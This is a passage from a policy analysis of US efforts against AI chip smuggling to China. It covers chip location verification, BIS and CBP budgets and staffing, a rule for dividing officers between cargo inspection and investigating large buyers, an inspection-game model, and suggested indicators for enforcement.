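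In the Supermicro case, such a test could have exposed the dummy servers without a visit, because a dummy server with a sticker on it cannot sign a random number. At Megaspeed, it could have narrowed a dispute over 50,000 chips to those that failed to respond. Inspectors would still have to look for those in person, since a smuggler can keep a chip offline. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also fake its response from another place, so the key has to be well protected.

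Nvidia has built software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, that customers can choose whether to install it, and that it would come first to Blackwell chips. Smugglers would not choose to install it, but it could still be useful if sellers made regular replies a condition of large sales. If a thousand chips then failed to reply, that would be a reason to visit the buyer.

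The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion. The original version would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a location mechanism in controlled chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had moved to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Even if Congress passed the original version before the end of the year, the requirement might not take effect until the middle of 2027.

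Nvidia has argued against building remote controls into its chips, saying that hackers could exploit them and foreign customers would lose trust. The hacking concern applies mainly to a switch that disables a chip. Software that only answers location requests gives an attacker less to exploit, though someone still has to secure its code. The concern about trust is harder to dismiss, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible tracking features in the H20. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who share that distrust may prefer chips without such features.

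A mandate would also do little about chips already sold. Some could gain the function through a software update, but owners of smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to install it.

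## Dividing officers and money between inspection and large buyers

In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators for everything it controls, from rifle parts to AI servers. They cannot watch every large buyer and also search cargo. Which job prevents more smuggling depends on how often an investigation succeeds, how long it takes and how easily smugglers find another supplier. Under plausible assumptions, most of any new effort should go to watching large buyers, but the conclusion would reverse if investigations succeeded moderately less often or took moderately longer.

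### Budgets, staff and caseloads

BIS spent $87 million on export enforcement in fiscal year 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). Kessler (2026) gave Congress the figures for the next two years in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| Fiscal year | BIS enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | BIS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | 247 (2024 figure) | $191 million |
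| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | $235 million |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 669 | $450 million |

These amounts cover all controlled goods, with no separate figure for AI chips. The 2027 request would also raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65.

Congress has not yet enacted a 2027 budget, and it may again give BIS less than it requested. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million, an increase of $112 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). President Trump signed the final spending act on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). It gave BIS $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), so the agency got about 39 percent of the increase it wanted.

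Both chambers have proposed more money for BIS in 2027. The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026)). That bill contains the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*). A Senate draft dated November 12 contains $414 million (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026)). A stopgap law extends current spending through December 11 (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*), so BIS entered December with roughly its 2026 budget.

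Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security are short of time. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* puts the average workload at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. At that caseload, an agent can give each case an average of two weeks a year. Elsewhere the request gives 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work.

At 23 cases each, 150 investigators have about 3,450 cases. Adding the 290 agents that BIS wants for 2027 would cut the average to about 8, or six and a half weeks per case. The average would surely fall by less than that, because the new agents would open more cases from the leads already waiting. Gregory Dunlap, a former head of the agency's Los Angeles office, expects more money to bring both faster investigations and more of them (Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach,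 Enforcement* (2025)).

Much less is known about CBP, which does not appear to have published a newer count of outbound officers than the 658 that GAO found in 2012. The difficulty is probably port officers' competing duties rather than a general shortage of officers. CBP has met its staffing targets for them in recent years, according to a GAO finding cited in Mondaq's *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount*. But a 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train that enters through a land crossing by 2027, as GAO notes. No law requires outbound inspections, according to HSToday, and the officers who carry them out are also looking for cash and guns.

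No single manager controls both the BIS and CBP budgets. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department and CBP to Homeland Security, and Congress funds the two departments through separate bills. A port director decides how many officers inspect exports, a BIS supervisor decides whether agents investigate a shipment or a buyer, and only Congress and the White House can move money from one agency to the other.

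### The allocation rule

Whoever decides, the aim is to keep as much computing power as possible from reaching China with the officers available. The rule is to move officers between inspecting shipments and investigating large buyers until the last officer-year spent on each stops the same number of H100e.

Each officer added to a team achieves less than the one before, because investigators start with the most suspicious large buyer and inspectors with the most suspicious route. Comparing the teams' average results is therefore the wrong way to divide officers between them. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the rule.

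| Officer-year | H100e prevented, large buyers | H100e prevented, inspection |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 400 |
| Second | 600 | 300 |
| Third | 350 | 200 |
| Fourth | 150 | 120 |

A manager with five officers should put three on large buyers and two on inspection, which prevents 2,650 H100e. Work on large buyers is more productive on average, but moving one of the inspectors to large buyers would gain 150 H100e and lose 300.

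### A worked example

The next example is also illustrative. It assumes that every chip counts as one H100e and that an investigation has a 5 percent chance of closing a channel, meaning a buyer and its suppliers, that moves 20,000 chips a year. If the channel would otherwise have run for one more year, the investigation prevents on average:

5% × 20,000 chips = 1,000 chips

October's seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport was about 240 chips, assuming eight per server, so the investigation is worth about four seizures of that size. The investigation is the better choice unless the same officers could make more than four such seizures by inspecting cargo.

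Suppose they could make two, or 480 chips. This is generous to inspection, because the public record since January 2024 contains only one check of AI chips by US customs officers, in the ALX Solutions case. To allow for delay and for smugglers who find other supplies, the full calculation is:

large buyer: chance of success × chips per year × years prevented × (1 − share replaced)

inspection: seizures × chips per seizure × (1 − share replaced)

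Each row below changes one assumption, except the fifth, which changes the replaced share for both.

| Change | Large buyer | Inspection | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 480 | Large buyer |
| Chance of success is 2% | 400 | 480 | Inspection |
| Channel closes nine months later | 250 | 480 | Inspection |
| Smugglers replace 70% of the channel's chips but no seized chips | 300 | 480 | Inspection |
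| Smugglers replace 70% of both | 300 | 144 | Large buyer |
| Channel moves 8,000 chips a year | 400 | 480 | Inspection |
| An inspector costs $200,000 and an agent $486,000 | 1,000 | 1,170 | Inspection |

The last row compares equal amounts of money instead of equal numbers of officers. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, BIS wants nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. That is about $486,000 per position. The figure of $200,000 per inspector is a guess.

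The inspectors would prevent more smuggling than the investigation if, with everything else unchanged, the investigation's chance of success fell below 2.4 percent, its delay passed about six months, or smugglers replaced more than 52 percent of the channel's chips. Smaller setbacks can have the same effect in combination. With a 4 percent chance of success, a three-month delay and a quarter of the chips replaced, the investigation prevents the smuggling of 450 chips, slightly fewer than the inspectors would.

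The 5 percent figure can be roughly checked against BIS's record in 2025, when it recorded 162 indictments and its investigators had roughly 3,900 cases, or about 4 indictments per 100 cases. The comparison is crude because one case can produce several indictments, an indictment does not necessarily close a channel, and a hold on sales can close one without any indictment. Large chip cases presumably also get more attention than the average case, so 5 percent may be too low for them.

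Delay is the bigger worry. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment 29 months later. An agency that waits for charges will often close a channel after most of the chips have gone through. If it imposes a hold as soon as the evidence justifies one, it stops many more of them, so the first new agents should probably work on shortening the time between a lead and a hold.

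Nobody has measured what share of lost chips buyers replace from other sources. The share is probably higher after a seizure than after a large buyer loses its supplier, because a reseller might fill a modest order of 240 chips from stock, while a buyer who loses a source of 20,000 chips a year has to find another supplier willing to deliver hundreds of servers a month. That favors work on large buyers, although a financier who stays free can set up another front company.

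At 5 percent odds, investigating a buyer beats two seizures only if the buyer's channel moves more than 9,600 chips a year. In Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, only Supermicro and Megaspeed were clearly above that threshold. If a trader moves a few hundred chips, an agent may make better use of two weeks by waiting for the cargo at the airport.

### Random checks and the inspection game

The example counts only the chips that officers seize. Inspection may also deter smugglers who never meet an inspector. Game theorists model this with a simple game called the inspection game. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed an early version in 1962 for arms control agreements.

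In the basic version, an exporter decides whether to smuggle and an officer decides whether to open the shipment, and neither knows the other's choice. The smuggler gains G if the goods get through and loses L if the officer opens the box. If the officer opens a share q of shipments, smuggling stops paying when:

q = G ÷ (G + L)

For a server that costs $190,000 and sells for $250,000, G is $60,000 and L is $190,000, so q is 24 percent. When the smuggler loses only the goods, q equals the break-even interception rate. If a smuggler who was caught also faced an expected punishment worth $250,000, q would fall to 12 percent.

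The officer faces a similar choice. Let k be the cost of opening a shipment and v the value of stopping a smuggled one. Opening boxes is worthwhile only if the share of shipments that contain smuggled chips is higher than:

s = k ÷ v

If an inspection costs $1,000 in staff time and delay, and stopping a smuggled server is worth $100,000 to the government, s is 1 percent.

Neither officers nor smugglers can settle on one fixed choice. Everyone would smuggle if officers never opened a shipment, but opening every shipment would deter all smuggling and make the inspections a waste of work. In equilibrium, officers open 24 percent of shipments at random, and smugglers use 1 percent of all shipments.

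In this model, harsher punishment lowers the inspection rate needed to deter smugglers, but the share of smuggled shipments stays at 1 percent because officers respond by opening fewer boxes. Smuggling falls only if inspections become cheaper, the government puts a higher value on stopping chips, or officers commit to a rate in advance. If an airport announced a rate just above 24 percent and kept to it, smugglers would have nothing to gain there. Keeping to it would be hard, because after a month of finding nothing, a port director will want to move those officers to passenger arrivals.

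The model assumes that smugglers know the inspection rate, that officers recognize the chips when they open the box, and that there is only one route. A 24 percent inspection rate is also practical only for a small group of shipments. Applied to all US exports, it would mean about 720,000 inspections a month. But if one airport handled 200 shipments a month of heavy computer equipment bound for Southeast Asia, it would mean 48 inspections, which at four officer-hours each would take little more than one full-time officer.

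### Leads, evidence and small shipments

Inspectors can also help investigators, who can use the serial numbers and false papers from a seized server. A chip that officers stop at the airport is never used in China, whereas chips that arrive before investigators close a channel may run for years.

More inspections will not produce more cases, though, if nobody can follow them up. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. Technical staff are another bottleneck. In its 2026 request, BIS counted 33 people who determine whether goods needed a license and who support about 150 investigators. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS had made 3,411 of these determinations in 2023, up from 2,222 ten years earlier. That is roughly 100 a year for each of the 33. If CBP doubled its holds on servers, some shipments might sit in a warehouse waiting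 for a determination. BIS asked for 38 more specialists in its 2027 request, who would help inspectors as much as investigators.

Officers also need to open some small shipments, because smugglers could otherwise split large ones to avoid inspection. A channel that moves 20,000 chips a year in 2,500 servers could send them in 25 shipments of 100 or 250 shipments of ten. If each smaller shipment added $5,000 in freight and paperwork, the added cost would be $500 per server, or 0.2 percent of its price in China. Smugglers could therefore get around a rule that exempted shipments of fewer than, say, 20 servers at very little cost.

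Splitting works badly against random checks. If officers open 1 percent of all shipments whatever their size, the chance that they open at least one is:

25 shipments: 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

250 shipments: 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ = 92%

The smuggler loses the same number of chips on average in both cases. But with 250 shipments, officers almost certainly get a serial number and a set of false papers, which an agent with enough time could use to trace the rest. Small random samples are most useful when investigators are ready to follow up on the results.

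### The costs and blind spots of inspection

Most searches find nothing. In the earlier example of a scoring rule that flagged one in every thousand lawful shipments, officers held 3,000 of them to find 30 smuggled ones. If each hold lasted three days, lawful exporters would bear 300 days of delay for every smuggled shipment found. Better information would reduce holds, but much of it has to come from investigators.

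American inspectors also never see a server that flies from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur. Suppose a quarter of smuggled chips cross US territory and officers stop 20 percent of those. They then stop 5 percent of all smuggled chips. If smugglers respond by moving half of their US traffic to other routes, that share falls to 2.5 percent. Seizures at US airports might look impressive just before they fell sharply, and a manager could mistake the drop for success.

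It is unclear how readily smugglers change routes. Hsu's group moved from Atlanta to New York after one detention, but the suspected syndicate in Malaysia apparently kept using the same airport after a seizure.

For chips in Asia, the United States can help other countries' officers inspect shipments and can post more of its own officers abroad. In mid-2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. BIS had 12 such officers worldwide at the time. Kessler's figure of 25 officials for 2026 may reflect new posts or a wider definition. An officer in Kuala Lumpur can visit buyers and also pass shipment details to Malaysian customs, so some of the 40 proposed posts would serve both jobs.

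The new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries increases the demand for such people. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers, which means more applications to review and more sites to check before the chips leave.

### What BIS, CNAS and critics recommend

BIS's plans for 2027 heavily favor investigation. Besides the agents, the officers abroad and the specialists, it wants 57 more positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). The agency says this would let it "strike earlier in the lifecycle of a violation". If so, the gain could be large, since a six-month delay is enough to cancel the advantage in the worked example. But cargo inspection is mostly CBP's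 job, so BIS's budget request does not show whether the money would be better spent on more inspectors.

CNAS supported the larger 2026 budget but put more weight on information. Besides location verification and stricter checks by sellers, it recommended that exporters notify BIS when controlled chips are exported or change owners, and that intelligence agencies give chip smuggling a higher priority. It also proposed rewarding whistleblowers and letting private parties sue violators and keep part of the penalty. The model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which CNAS credits with helping to collect $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011.

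These measures could make each agent more productive. If a salesperson's tip raised the chance of closing the 20,000-chip channel from 5 to 10 percent, the same investigation would stop another 1,000 chips on average. But rewards depend on collecting a penalty, so an employee of a large server maker has much more to gain from reporting than a warehouse worker at a shell company. A notification rule would mainly catch smugglers who buy from honest companies. A smuggler would not report the sale to China, but investigators could see the last reported owner of the chips.

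Few of the critics oppose a larger enforcement budget outright, and even Dorsey, who favors cuts to many federal programs, called for more money. But several object to what the budget leaves out. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's commentary, says almost all of the increase goes to enforcement rather than licensing support. In *Mind the Gap*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Powers (2026) warns that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it stresses enforcement. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) similarly notes that government training has slowed while penalties rise. This matters because sellers' checks are the cheapest way to stop a large front company, and a distributor that does not understand the rules will miss one. Dunlap, however, thinks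 a bigger budget would also bring more outreach.

Other critics doubt that money is the main constraint. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former officials allege that the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, hiring more agents might only produce more evidence that the department doesn't act on. The allegations do not show how many chips quicker action would have stopped.

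GAO's criticism is the most useful for dividing officers. GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and last made a bureau-wide one in 2016. BIS said it had used a staffing model to work out how many people it needed, but did not include the model in the material it gave GAO. About 9 percent of BIS's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024, so filling 370 new enforcement posts could take years. The most important gap is that BIS's workload figures leave out how long each task takes. Without that information, nobody can calculate what an officer-year achieves in either job, so the allocation rule can't be applied.

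### Whether enforcement pays for itself

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in 2026 that new agents would more than pay for themselves in fines. CNAS had made a similar argument, and the figures for fiscal year 2025 support it. BIS enforcement brought in $278 million that year, about $3.20 for every dollar of its budget, or about $2.10 without the $95 million Cadence penalty.

In fiscal year 2024, by contrast, BIS reported about $6.5 million in civil penalties, nearly $5 million in criminal fines, nearly $3 million in forfeitures and over $15 million in restitution. The total was about $30 million, or 34 cents for every dollar spent on enforcement.

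BIS also says each special agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. At $486,000 per new position, the return would be nearly seven to one. But a few huge settlements raise the average, including $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecom company ZTE and $300 million from the disk drive maker Seagate. In 2024, civil and criminal fines came to only about $77,000 per investigator, a sixth of the cost of a new position. The average also reflects cases that existing agents chose first, and the next 290 agents may find fewer like them.

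CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million it gave as BIS's annual enforcement budget. But $55 million matches only the part of that budget that the government classifies as defense spending. The full enforcement budget for 2024 was $86 million, so the profits were about 1.6 times as large. CNAS also argued that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, but the government can collect that much only from violators who have the money.

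Fines are a poor guide to dividing officers. Established companies such as Cadence and Applied Materials have paid the largest penalties, in cases unrelated to AI chips. An agent who stopped a shell company from shipping 1,000 chips might bring in no fines, and one who deterred it from ordering them would have no case to show. If managers judged agents by revenue, agents would have good reason to leave chip smugglers alone. Enforcement has paid for itself in some years and may do so again, but a larger budget has to be justified by the computing power it keeps out of China.

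### What to track instead of seizure counts

BIS's figures show how unreliable a count of seizures can be. The agency reported more than 2,600 seizures for fiscal year 2024 and 232 for 2025, a fall of 91 percent, while detentions hardly changed, going from more than 700 to 705. A real drop that large seems unlikely, so BIS probably changed what it counts as a seizure. GAO examined another BIS measure, which combines detentions, seizures, warning letters and cases that led to charges. That total rose from 1,403 in 2013 to 1,846 in 2023, but like the seizure count, it doesn't account for the size of each action.

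A manager would learn more from these indicators:

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power stopped | H100e by model, with separate totals for goods stopped before export and in transit | Seizures rise but H100e does not |
| Smuggling found at random | Share of randomly opened shipments with undeclared AI chips, by route | The share rises on routes with few inspections |
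| Time to a hold | Median days from the first credible lead to a hold on sales | Suppliers deliver large orders in the meantime |
| Waiting leads | Number that no agent has reviewed within 30 days | The backlog grows after inspections increase |
| Servers found at large buyers | Share of randomly chosen serial numbers that inspectors locate | Machines are missing or will not turn on |
| Returning smugglers | Share of closed channels whose organizers order again within a year | New front companies have the same financiers |
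| Prices in China | Markup over the world price for the same model, each month | The markup falls while demand is steady |
| Cost to lawful trade | Hours of delay for shipments that officers release | Delays grow without more smuggled chips found |

Managers should keep the results of random and targeted inspections separate, because only the random ones can show how common smuggling is. Random samples have to be fairly large. If officers open 300 randomly chosen shipments on a route and find no smuggled chips, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of shipments contain any. If they open only 30 and find none, they can be equally confident only that the share is below about 10 percent.

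A new export license or a Chinese import ban can move chip prices in China within weeks, so a manager should check the dates of policy changes before attributing a price change to enforcement.

Staff can also improve some of these numbers without stopping any chips. The easiest way to shorten the time to a hold is to put one on every buyer that looks slightly odd, so BIS should also record how many holds it later lifts and how long honest buyers waited.
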